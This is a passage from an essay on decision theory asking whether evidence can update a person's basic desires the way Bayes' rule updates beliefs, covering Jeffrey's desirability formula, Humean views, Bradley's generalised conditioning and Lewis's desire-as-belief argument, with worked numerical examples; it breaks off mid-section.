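# Uncertainty about one's own desires: whether outcomes can turn a prior over preferences into a posterior

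## Beliefs, desires and what an update needs

An agent (anything that can deliberate and act) may be uncertain about what it wants as well as about what is true. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine in choice, has a standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, Bayes' rule, but no agreed rule for revising desires. With such a rule, an agent could use the outcome of an action to turn a prior over preferences (the probabilities it gives to rival accounts of what it wants) into a posterior (the probabilities it gives them afterwards). Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this is possible, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by it.

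A woman who has never eaten durian buys one, looks forward to it, takes a bite and says, "I found out I don't want this." She may have learned something about the fruit, that it tastes foul, when she never wanted to eat anything foul. She may have learned something about herself, that she was a person who dislikes durian even before she had heard of it. Or she may have learned nothing about what she wanted, and the bite replaced a wish to eat durian with a wish not to.

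*Preference vs Aversion*, a set of course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, retells a story about the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon for the first time, then drank red wine and fell mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the watermelon stall. He discovered that he had an aversion to the fruit only when he saw and tasted it there. It is hard to explain why he set out if he was already averse when he woke up, or how a bite of good melon could have made him averse if he was not.

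Experiments on rats suggest that he was already averse and had yet to find out. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reviews work in which experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution, and then made the rats thirsty. The rats worked harder for the solution only if they had first drunk some while thirsty. But tasting can also change what someone likes. In *Flavor evaluative conditioning and contingency awareness* (2007), people drank one flavour mixed with sugar and another mixed with something bitter, and in a later test preferred the flavour that had come with sugar. The effect appeared only in people who knew which flavour had been paired with which taste.

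### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities. When it receives evidence E, its new probability for a hypothesis H is its old probability for H given E. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe this step, conditioning, as the updating rule that Bayesians favour. Bayes' rule gives the number:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) the posterior, and P(E | H) the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses.

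Suppose the woman thinks, before she bites, that her durian has a 0.25 chance of being spoiled. A spoiled durian gives a foul mouthful nine times in ten, and a sound one does so one time in ten. She bites, and the mouthful is foul. Before the bite, the chance of "spoiled and foul" was 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the chance of "sound and foul" was 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so the total chance of a foul mouthful was 0.3. Her posterior for "spoiled" is 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75.

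The same arithmetic works for a hypothesis about her own desires. If "I dislike durian" replaces "this durian is spoiled" and the numbers stay the same, she ends up 75% confident that she dislikes durian. Psychologists already use Bayes' rule to model how people infer each other's goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models an observer who watches a figure move through a maze and infers which object it is heading for. The observer starts with a prior over goals and gets the likelihood of each move given each goal from a model of planning, in which the figure usually but not always takes the most efficient route. Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the likelihoods into a posterior over goals. The paper's three experiments gave quantitative support to the idea that people reason roughly like this, at least about simple animated mazes.

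The observer in the maze task, though, assumes that the figure has a goal to infer. The woman with the durian is both observer and figure, and part of the dispute is whether she had a settled attitude to durian before she bit into it.

### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent wants an outcome. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it covers everything that motivates the agent, such as cravings, moral commitments, self-image and terror, whether or not the agent is aware of it. Utility in this sense doesn't measure pleasure or welfare, so a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be doing what has most utility for her.

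Utility numbers come from choices under risk. On the orthodox theory, a rational agent prefers whichever option has the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we assign Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0, and she finds a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

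The zero point and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary. We could instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, which would give Bangkok 4, without changing any preference. So two people can agree on every ranking and every lottery while one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option, and their utilities will not reflect this difference. The same lack of information causes trouble for a single agent that has several candidate utility functions and does not know which is its own.

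### How beliefs enter into desires

Someone who wants a hammer usually wants it for some further purpose, such as hanging a picture. This is a derived desire, because it depends on a belief about what the hammer will do and disappears if the person loses that belief. Someone who wants a headache to stop typically wants that for its own sake, which makes it a basic desire.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory in the 1960s, found the rule that links derived desires to beliefs:

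V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w), summed over worlds w

A world is a complete way things could be, detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The desirability of A, V(A), is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, each weighted by its probability given A. If the weights were unconditional probabilities, any unlikely proposition would get a value near zero, even if it were very desirable. *Supposition and Choice* uses a more neutral definition, with the probabilities the agent would have after revising her beliefs to accommodate A, because decision theorists disagree about how to do that revision when A is an action. Conditional probability is less contentious for desirability than for choice. Hájek and Pettit point out that even David Lewis, who rejected it as a guide to choice, thought it adequate for desirability.

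In the durian example, suppose a pleasant mouthful is worth 10, a foul one −10, and no mouthful 0. Before the first bite, the chance of a foul mouthful is 0.3, so a mouthful is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, and she wants it. After a foul first bite, she is 75% confident that the fruit is spoiled. The chance that the next mouthful is foul is now 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 (assuming that one mouthful bears on the next only through the state of the fruit), so it is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4. Conditioning alone has changed her desire from 4 to −4, with the values 10 and −10 held fixed. Similarly, a person can want to go to a party, stop wanting to after hearing that Bob will be there, and want to again after hearing that there will be free beer, all with the same basic desires.

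So evidence can update derived desires. It is harder to say whether it can update V(w), the values of the worlds themselves. Conditioning changes P but not V(w), and any probabilities are compatible with any values for the worlds. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* leaves open whether anything should constrain how basic desires change over time.

Desires do change, including desires for things for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a fan who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for the sake of their winning, a desire nobody is born with. It also describes a proposal on which a baby comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake because her presence so often precedes a full stomach and a dry bottom. But a change in desire is not necessarily an update, just as a blow to the head can change a belief without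 being evidence.

"Direction of fit" is a common explanation of why beliefs answer to evidence and desires do not. Beliefs are meant to match the world, while desires are meant to have the world match them. If the woman believes that her durian is sound but it is spoiled, her belief is wrong and she should drop it. If she wants it to be sound, the spoilage doesn't make her desire wrong, and she should look for another durian. On this view, a bad outcome can count against a belief about how things would turn out, but never against the desire that they turn out well.

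The direction-of-fit metaphor is hard to spell out. It might be about what ought to conform to what, or about causes (the world tends to produce true beliefs, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them). There is little sign of a consensus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Lauria and Deonna (2017) include direction of fit among the dogmas they want readers to re-examine in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*. The metaphor seems a weak basis for ruling out updates on basic desires, although it does put the burden of explanation on anyone who thinks such updates occur.

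### The four requirements

To run Bayes' rule on the values themselves, and to act on the result, an agent needs four things.

1. **A set of hypotheses.** The woman had "spoiled" and "sound" to divide her probability between. For desires the hypotheses are rival utility functions. One that she has never considered has no prior, and one with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever she tastes.
2. **Something that makes one of them true.** The durian was spoiled or sound before she bit it, and her 0.75 was confidence in a fact about it. If no fact about her or about anything else makes "durian is worth −10 to me" true or false, then there is nothing for a probability of 0.75 to be confidence in.
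3. **A likelihood.** A grimace is evidence about her utility function only if grimaces are more probable under some candidates than under others. Baker and colleagues got their likelihoods from a model of how goals lead to movements. A person learning from her own reactions needs a similar model of how values lead to feelings, and it has to allow for bad moods, head colds and spoiled fruit.
4. **A common scale for the utilities.** Conditioning can do without this, but choosing cannot. Say she gives probability 0.25 to the hypothesis that she prefers durian to mango and 0.75 to the reverse. Score the preferred fruit 1 and the other 0 under each hypothesis. Durian then has expected utility 0.25 and mango 0.75, so she should take the mango. Now multiply the durian-lover's utilities by ten, which leaves the durian-lover's preferences exactly as they were. Durian comes out at 2.5, mango stays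 at 0.75, and the advice has flipped with no new evidence.

The zero points, unlike the units, cancel out in this last case, but only because the probabilities of the two hypotheses are the same whichever fruit she picks. If an agent's choice could change those probabilities, the zero points would matter too.

Anyone who claims that outcomes can update basic desires must explain all four things an update needs, and a critic of the claim should be able to say which one is missing.

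### Three ways to be uncertain about a goal

A donor can fund one of two programmes. One would teach two people to read, and the other would let two more people live to sixty. She says she is uncertain what she wants.

She may prefer one of the programmes without knowing which. A friend who has watched her give money away for years might be able to say. This is plausible, since people are often wrong about their own motives. The second requirement is easy to meet in this case, because her preference is a fact about her psychology and her behaviour is evidence of it.

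Or she may not know what is good. She knows she wants to fund the better programme but cannot tell which one is better. A record of her past donations would not help her much. If anything makes one hypothesis true, it is a fact about the value of reading and of long life, and whether such facts exist is a separate dispute.

She may also have no settled preference. Then there is nothing to discover, and "a 50% chance that I prefer the reading programme" misdescribes her state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair of programmes to question whether a rational agent must be able to compare everything. Many philosophers think not, though most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in adding that the agent should be able to fill the gaps without contradicting herself. Some apparent preferences may be gaps of this kind. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein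 and Paul Slovic, people chose between two bets, each worth about $4 on average, and then named what they would pay to play each one. They would often pay more for the bet they had rejected. Perhaps they had no preference between the bets until someone asked, and the form of the question determined which preference they formed.

### The positions

David Hume and his followers hold that evidence changes beliefs and, through them, derived desires, but never basic ones. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as it believes the thing is good. Work on adaptive utility treats a person's tastes as unknown quantities that she learns through experience. In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, desires are probabilities over the outcomes an agent expects to bring about. Some psychologists argue that choices create preferences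 as well as revealing them. Some AI researchers have proposed agents whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences. Such an agent's uncertainty about its own goal is uncertainty about what that person wants.

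## The view that evidence changes beliefs but never basic desires

On Hume's view, as Hájek and Pettit describe it, rationality never requires someone with a given belief to have a particular desire, or the reverse. So two people could agree on every fact, reason without error and still want opposite things. Modern Humeans conclude that evidence cannot give people a reason to change which things they want for their own sake.

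### Why there would be no likelihood

The best argument for the Humean view is that Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, and a basic desire cannot be true or false. A foul mouthful of durian was evidence of spoilage because spoiled fruit is more likely to give one than sound fruit. Suppose we replace "spoiled" and "sound" with "a foul mouthful is worth −10" and "a foul mouthful is worth −5", and read these as basic desires of different strengths. Having a desire of either strength means wanting the world to be a certain way, not believing that it is. No fact about the world could make −10 correct and −5 incorrect, so we cannot ask how probable a grimace would be in each case.

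This is easily confused with a case in which someone learns about her own desires. "She strongly dislikes foul mouthfuls" is a claim about her psychology, and a grimace is more probable if it is true. A Humean can accept that she might learn this from her own grimaces, as a doctor might learn it by watching her. But then only her belief about her desire has changed, and the desire is as strong as before. The philosopher Richard Bradley makes a similar distinction in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015). He holds that an observer's description of someone's utilities is true or false of that person. When the person herself is working out what to do, in his view, she is making up her mind about the options, and her value judgements are neither true nor false.

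The argument depends on the premise that a basic desire cannot be correct or incorrect, and the direction-of-fit metaphor does not prove it. Disagreement between fully informed people seems to me better support. Suppose two friends agree about the food, the heat and the flies at a garden lunch, but only one likes being outdoors for its own sake. If they disagreed about whether it would rain, they could wait and see, but here they both expect to see the same things. Anyone who thinks one of them is mistaken has to say what the mistake is about.

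### A change of desire with fixed values

Most changes in what people want do not require a change in their basic desires. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives the example of a man with hay fever whose friend sometimes serves lunch outside. The friend's choice depends on whether he can be bothered to set the table there, not on the pollen. The guest enjoys eating outside when there is little pollen, but he expects a lot.

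Bradley gives no numbers, so suppose the guest cares only about where he eats and how much pollen there is. Eating outside is worth 10 to him on a low-pollen day and −6 on a high-pollen day. Eating inside is worth −1 on a low-pollen day, because he is missing a good afternoon, and 3 on a high-pollen day, because he is relieved to have avoided the pollen. He starts with a probability of 0.25 for low pollen, and a forecast then raises it to 0.75.

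| | Value if pollen is low | Value if pollen is high | Desirability before the forecast | Desirability after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating outside | 10 | −6 | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−6) = −2 | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−6) = 6 |
| Eating inside | −1 | 3 | 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 3 = 2 | 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0 |

The forecast changes his hope from eating inside to eating outside, but the four values in the middle of the table stay the same.

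Bradley adds a rescaling step. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how good it would be to learn that something is true. A certainty is no news, so Bradley keeps its value at zero. If the friend is equally likely to choose either table, the average over the guest's four possibilities was 0 before the forecast and is 3 after it, because the day now looks better than he had expected. Bradley subtracts this 3 from every desirability, which gives 3 for outside and −3 for inside. So "the values of worlds stay fixed" means that the differences between them stay fixed. Jeffrey and others define conditional desirability without the subtraction, but the guest's preferences are the same either way.

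Evidence can also change what someone expects an option to bring. In another of Bradley's examples, a friend always serves either take-away pizza, which the guest rather likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. The guest's wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time. He concludes that the friend will serve pizza, and he finds the invitation much more attractive.

A Humean can explain much of what we call finding out what we want as a change in belief. Suppose a student who has always wanted to be a lawyer spends a summer at a law firm and then says she doesn't want to be one after all. She may have learned that the job consists mostly of reading contracts alone, which she has never wanted to do. If so, her desire to be a lawyer was derived from other desires and from what she believed about the job.

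This explanation is limited because conditioning covers only the effects of what someone learns, and an experience can have other effects. Bradley mentions people who learn about the consequences of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, or who discover a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Their other attitudes may well change too, in ways that do not follow from the information. For example, tasting the durian could have put the woman off fruit for a week, while hearing from a friend that it was foul could not.

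The Humean view may also be true only by definition. The economist Ken Binmore calls a preference intrinsic if nothing that happens would change it. Bradley amends this to say that nothing we could learn would change it. Evidence cannot change preferences like that, but Bradley sees no reason to believe that we have any. People want to be rich and healthy, but not if this makes others envious enough to kill them, and he thinks that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

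The Humean can reply by attaching basic values to complete worlds. A world in which someone is rich and envied already includes whatever the envious do, so there is no further fact to learn about it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a more manageable version, attaching basic values only to combinations of the things an agent ultimately cares about, like the four in the table. I think this answers the charge of emptiness, but it makes basic desires rather unlike the ones people report, because few of us could say what we think of every combination.

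### Explaining new tastes without a change in tastes

Some changes in desire are harder to explain by new information. People come to love music that once bored them, perhaps without learning any fact that explains the change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to explain even these cases while assuming that tastes stay the same over time and are much the same in everyone.

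They distinguish the goods people buy from the things people ultimately want, which they call commodities. Households produce commodities for themselves out of goods, time and skill. For music, the utility function is

U = U(M, Z), with M = M(t, S)

M is the amount of music appreciation a person produces, Z is all other commodities, t is the time she spends on music, and S is her skill at appreciating it. Listening now increases S later.

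Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth 2 to her and she could spend the hour on something else worth 4. As a novice she gets one unit from an hour of music, so she does something else (unless she is looking ahead to the skill she would gain). With more experience she gets three units, worth 6, so she listens. Her behaviour has changed because she now gets more appreciation from each hour, while the value of each unit is the same as before.

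Past use of heroin has the opposite effect, reducing the euphoria that the same amount produces later. If a user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back little as it takes more heroin to produce, he will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Fashion, on this account, serves an unchanging desire for social distinction, and advertising changes what people believe they will get from a product. Older people keep to old customs because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

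The advertising case fits the Humean account of derived desires well, since a change in the consumer's beliefs changes what she wants. The music case differs because the listener acquires a skill and need not have received any evidence.

But skill at appreciation is hard to observe, and an economist could assume it has changed whenever behaviour changes. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by its results. They derive some testable predictions, for example that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption only a little for addictions like heroin and much more for addictions like music. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

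A hockey fan who wants a Blue Jackets win for its own sake is a difficult case for this view. Its defenders could say that he uses the team to produce excitement or a sense of belonging. His desire for a win would then be derived, not basic as it seems. The view looks more useful as a method for economists than as an account of what fans want. Hargreaves Heap (2024) writes in *What to Do about Preference Change?* that economics has mostly ignored changes in preference. If that is right, economists have largely kept to the view in practice.

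A Humean can hold the weaker view that evidence cannot give anyone a reason to change a basic desire, and still accept that basic desires change all the time through habit, age, illness or falling in love.

### How a change in basic desire differs from conditioning

In a version of the lunch example with no forecast, the probability of low pollen is still 0.25, but over the winter the guest has come to like being outdoors for its own sake. This adds 5 to the value of eating outside, whatever the pollen level. The values of eating outside in low and high pollen rise from 10 and −6 to 15 and −1, while the values of eating inside stay at −1 and 3. Eating outside now has desirability 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × (−1) = 3, compared with 2 for eating inside.

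He now hopes to eat outside, just as he did after the forecast, so we could not tell the two changes apart by asking only where he would like to sit. We could tell them apart by asking how strong his preference would be if he knew the pollen level. Originally, eating outside was better by 11 when pollen was low, and eating inside was better by 9 when it was high. The forecast changes neither gap. The change over the winter makes them 16 and 4, which conditioning could not do. A change in the unit of utility could not do this either, because it would multiply both gaps by the same number.

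Bradley's formula for revising desires has room for both kinds of change. Divide the possibilities into cells A₁, A₂ and so on. Let v and w be desirabilities before and after the change, and q the new probabilities. Then

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X), summed over the cells

If a cell becomes more or less desirable, everything inside it goes up or down by the same amount. For the forecast, the cells are "low pollen" and "high pollen". Both go down by the 3 that Bradley subtracts, so any change in preference comes from the new probabilities. For the change over the winter, the cells are "outside" and "inside". The probabilities don't change, and "outside" gains 5 relative to "inside".

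The formula depends on a condition that Bradley calls rigidity, which requires that the person's preferences on the supposition that a given cell is true do not change. The guest meets this condition in the winter case because low pollen is still worth 16 more to him than high pollen when he eats outside. Bradley proves that if a person meets this condition and has coherent preferences before and after the revision, the formula can represent that revision.

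*The kinematics of belief and desire* deals with changes in desire that come from changes in belief, and sets aside changes in taste. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models. In ordinary conditioning, only the agent's information changes. In another model, her prior beliefs can change as well. The third, which he calls generalised conditioning and which uses the formula above, is the only one in which her fundamental desires can change too.

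This does little to challenge the Humean view, because the formula takes the guest's extra 5 as an input and works out what else he should want. It does not determine whether he should have gained the 5. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence also takes some inputs as given, such as the new probabilities someone forms after a glimpse in bad light. But a glimpse can mislead because there is a fact about what was seen, and a Humean will deny that there is any such fact about the extra 5.

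Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that the model is unrealistic, neglects an important way in which preferences change, and ignores how an agent can use her existing preferences to decide how to revise them. Dietrich and List (2011) offer an alternative in *A model of non-informational preference change*. They treat each option as a bundle of features, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. An experience can change which features motivate her. After a bad crash, for instance, a driver who cared only about a car's speed might start to care about its safety, even if the crash taught her nothing about cars. This seems to me a more natural description of many changes than a number that rises by 5. But evidence still does not justify the change, and a Humean can accept this account.

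### Deliberating about what to want

The main objection to the Humean view is that people seem to reason about what to want for its own sake. In an example from Bradley's book, someone knows every specification of the latest Porsche and Ferrari but is still unsure whether speed matters more than safety or comfort, and no fact about either car would help. Bradley points out that if her values only expressed the preferences she already has, it would hardly make sense for her to ask how much she should value speed. Yet people do ask such questions and worry about getting the answers wrong.

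Humeans reply, in part, that less of this deliberation concerns basic desires than it seems. The buyer may be trying to imagine how it would feel to drive fast every day, or how her family would react, and these are factual questions about her life, though not about the cars. She may also notice that two of her preferences conflict and change one to make them consistent, which Humeans have always allowed reason to do.

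If a question still remains, the Humean can say that the buyer settles it by making up her mind. Bradley represents an agent with unsettled attitudes by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a desirability function, and deliberation can shrink the set. Conditioning also rules out candidates, but deliberation doesn't require the agent to assign them probabilities. If the buyer decides that safety matters more, she drops the functions that rank speed higher, even though she hasn't observed anything that was more likely under the functions she keeps.

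I find this reply convincing for the buyer who would be happy with either choice, but less convincing for someone who thinks she has cared too much about speed for years. She feels she has noticed a mistake. The Humean can say that she now disapproves of her old desire, or that she expects to regret acting on it, and evidence can bear on what she will regret. But she might reject that description and say that she would have been wrong even if she had never come to regret it.

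Bradley takes a middle position, which he calls moderate Humeanism. On this view, rationality requires only that a person's attitudes be consistent with each other, but her values can still be better or worse by other standards. Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thinks this man is irrational. Bradley thinks the man may be mistaken, but is irrational only if he accepts that pains on Tuesdays should count equally.

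But if the man can be mistaken, there may be something for him to find out. Opponents of this view must then explain what would make one answer correct, and what he could observe that would be more probable if that answer were correct. The most direct proposal is that wondering what to want for its own sake is wondering what is good, and that a person's desire is a belief about the answer. David Lewis argued that no rational agent who updates by Bayes' rule could have desires of that kind.

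## The view that desires are beliefs about what is good

Suppose the donor choosing between two programmes wants something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. Her desires could then respond to evidence as her beliefs do. She starts with a probability of 0.5 that funding the reading programme would be good. A friend whose moral judgement she trusts then recommends it. She thinks he would do so with probability 0.8 if it were good and 0.2 if it were not. By Bayes' rule her new probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so her desire for the programme also rises from 0.5 to 0.8. She already knew how many people would learn to read, so the friend has told her nothing new about what the programme would do.

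David Lewis formulated this view, the desire-as-belief thesis, to refute it. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1988) defends Hume against opponents who think that nobody can believe something would be good without wanting it, and *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1996) gives a simpler refutation. The thesis seems to meet all four requirements. The hypotheses are "funding the programme is good" and "it is not good", a fact about goodness makes one of them true, the friend's recommendation has a likelihood under each, and degrees of belief supply a common scale from 0 to 1.

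Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that "good" here could mean "would satisfy her considered desires" rather than "morally good", a reading that someone who denies that there are moral facts could accept. They also think a Humean could accept the thesis as a requirement of rationality, since it doesn't imply that a belief and a desire are ever the same state of mind. Some philosophers do hold that desires are beliefs, for example about what one has reason to do. Hunger is a difficult case for them, because people can be hungry while believing that they have no reason to eat. Lewis's argument threatens any of these views that sets the strength of a desire equal to the strength of a belief.

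### Lewis's argument

Let A be any proposition, such as "the reading programme gets funded", and let A° be the proposition that A is good. P(A°) is the probability the agent assigns to A°, and V(A) is how desirable A is to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument has four steps.

1. According to the thesis, V(A) = P(A°) for every rational agent at all times.
2. If she learns A, her probability for A° becomes P(A° | A). The thesis still applies to her, so the desirability of A becomes P(A° | A) too.
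3. Learning A does not change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
4. Therefore P(A° | A) = P(A°).

So A and A° must be probabilistically independent, so that learning one does not change the probability of the other. The thesis applies at all times, so an agent who happens to meet this condition today must still meet it whatever she learns next, and Lewis showed that she cannot.

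Suppose another foundation has already decided whether to fund the reading programme, and the donor doesn't know what it decided. She gives probability 0.5 to "funded" and 0.5 to "good", and treats them as independent. She visits the foundation's archive, where the staff, who judge proposals reliably, keep the file of every proposal that was funded or good and shred the rest. She finds the programme's file, and so learns only that the programme was funded, or is good, or both. Then she learns that it was funded.

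| | At the start | After finding the file | After learning it was funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded and good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Funded and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Not funded and good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Not funded and not good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total probability of "good" | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Once she has found the file, her probability for "good" is 2/3, but her probability for "good" given "funded" is still 1/2, so the two propositions are no longer independent. According to the thesis, her desire for the programme to be funded should be 2/3 when she finds the file and drop to 1/2 when she hears that it was funded. But by Invariance, this news should not change her desire.

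Other evidence causes the same problem. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use the example of learning that A and A° are not both true. Suppose the donor started again and heard from a reliable source that this foundation never funds anything good. Her probability for "good" would then be 1/3, and it would fall to 0 when she learned that the programme had been funded.

Hájek and Pettit note that the two sides of the equation can differ widely in either direction, so the argument also works against the weaker claim that desire is close to belief in goodness, or proportional to it. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's result.

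In the example, the donor revises her beliefs about goodness by ordinary conditioning, from 1/2 to 2/3 and back to 1/2, without difficulty. Only the claim that her desire always equals one of these beliefs fails. Lewis's theorem therefore leaves open whether evidence can bear on what is good, and whether her desires can depend in some other way on her answer to that question.

### Desire as expected goodness

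The donor's change of mind in the archive is reasonable. Finding the file suggested that the programme was good, because the staff keep good proposals. But they also keep everything the foundation funded, so once she hears that the foundation funded the programme, the file no longer suggests that the programme is good.

She could have worked this out before she heard the news. To judge how much she wants the programme to have been funded, she should ask how good things would be if it had been, and on that supposition the file is no evidence of quality. So her desire should have been 1/2 all along. The simple thesis gives 2/3 because it uses her overall probability for "good", which includes cases where the programme is good but nobody funded it.

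The philosopher Huw Price proposed this correction in 1989. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) discusses a version in which V(A) = P(A° | A), so desire matches a conditional belief. Learning A cannot make this equation false, because the right-hand side already supposes that A is true. The agent can also keep Invariance and condition on any proposition.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives a more general version. He sorts complete worlds by how good they are and lets Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. A rational agent then desires A to the degree

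V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A), summed over degrees of goodness i

This is Jeffrey's formula for desirability with the value of a world replaced by its goodness. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. As Bradley and Stefánsson report his view, the two sides disagree about what makes a world good, since a Humean will say that people's desires ultimately determine this.

The formula allows for more than two degrees of goodness, which matters even apart from updating. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and are in equal danger of drowning. We are nearly certain, say with probability 0.95, that saving Ann would be good, and we think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving only Ann. On the simple thesis, the probability that saving both is good would then have to be about 1.9. To keep it from exceeding 1, we would have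 to be at most 50% confident that saving Ann is good, and with six friends in the water, at most one-sixth confident about each of them.

If goodness comes in degrees, we can be nearly certain that saving Ann is good to degree 5 and that saving both is good to degree 10. The zero point of a utility scale is usually arbitrary, but the simple thesis fixes it at whatever is certainly not good, so "twice as desirable" has a meaning. If letting both drown is at zero, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann when we would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. That attitude is ordinary, so the simple thesis looks false whether or not Lewis's own argument succeeds.

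Lewis had a different objection to equations like Price's. He thought Price's proposal amounted to a view he called Desire by Necessity, on which V(A) is the probability, given A, that something objectively good happens. On that view, two rational people who started with the same probabilities and saw the same evidence must want the same things. Lewis regarded this as a consistent kind of anti-Humeanism, but not the kind he was trying to refute. Campbell replies that the equation allows each person to have her own standard of goodness, so people who agree about everything can still want different things. Either way, the objection bears on who should accept the view, but it doesn't show that the view is inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

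Campbell lists Ruth Weintraub, Steven Daskal, Price, Broome and others among the critics who think Lewis's equation was never a plausible statement of the anti-Humean view. They seem to be right, given the archive and water examples. Someone who thinks desires should follow beliefs about goodness has no reason to ignore how good A would be in the circumstances where it would happen, or to treat saving one life and saving two as equally good.

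### Whether learning A changes how desirable it is

Bradley and Stefánsson blame Invariance. They rescale desirabilities as Bradley did in the lunch example, so that a certainty, being no news, always keeps the same value. If T is a proposition that is certain from the start, then

V(T) = V(A) × P(A) + V(not A) × P(not A)

As A becomes more probable, the second term approaches zero and V(A) approaches V(T). Someone who is almost sure of surviving the day would not be thrilled to hear that she will, though she would be devastated to hear that she won't. She might pay a good deal to make something true, but would pay nothing if she knew it was already true. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they lack.

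Without the rescaling, Invariance holds automatically. As Williams (2010) shows in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, if the values of worlds stay fixed, V(A) depends only on those values and on the probabilities given A, and learning A changes neither. Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, counts Jeffrey among those who assume Invariance or something close to it. So whether Invariance is true depends on whether V(A) is supposed to measure how good things would be if A were true or how much better they would be than expected.

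A defender of the simple thesis could choose the second meaning, but it would not serve the thesis well. Suppose the donor is 90% sure that funding the programme is good, and a certainty has a desirability of 0.5. When she learns that the programme has been funded, the desirability of funding it falls to 0.5, and so, according to the thesis, does her confidence that funding it is good. Learning that it has been funded would be a strange reason to become less confident. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers have changed, and that her ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay the same. That answer is reasonable for a scale with a movable zero point, but then P(A°) no longer measures how sure she is that the programme is good in the ordinary sense.

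Lewis had an argument for Invariance that does not mention scales. Any proposition is made up of complete possibilities, and a complete possibility specifies what is good. An agent can therefore value it by the standard it specifies, without consulting her own opinions about goodness. Lewis asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to be in excruciating pain for ever. He thought he had to say that this would be very good. He was sure that pain is not good, but this affected only how probable he took the case to be.

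Bradley and Stefánsson object that the argument requires far more value facts than an anti-Humean needs to believe in. The possibility would have to settle whether pain is good, whether it is good that pain is good, and so on, and eventually whether the possibility itself is good. Someone can think that rain tomorrow would be good without having a view on whether it is good that rain would be good.

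Bradley and List add an example in which an agent's preferences about value facts reasonably depend on her beliefs about ordinary facts. Suppose how good an athlete someone is depends on how much each event in a decathlon counts. A poor sprinter who is good at the high jump will hope that the high jump counts for more. If she is told she will do well in the 100 metres, she may start to hope that sprinting counts for more. This shows that people can have preferences about which standards are correct, although an agent who only wants whatever is good by the correct standard, like the one in Lewis's example about pain, need not have such preferences.

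### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List also show that an agent can satisfy both the simple thesis and Invariance if she learns only certain kinds of thing. They describe each world as a pair, consisting of a factual state (which programmes got funded, who learned to read) and an evaluative state (what is good). They then suppose that the agent treats the two as independent, so that

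P(world) = P(factual state) × P(evaluative state)

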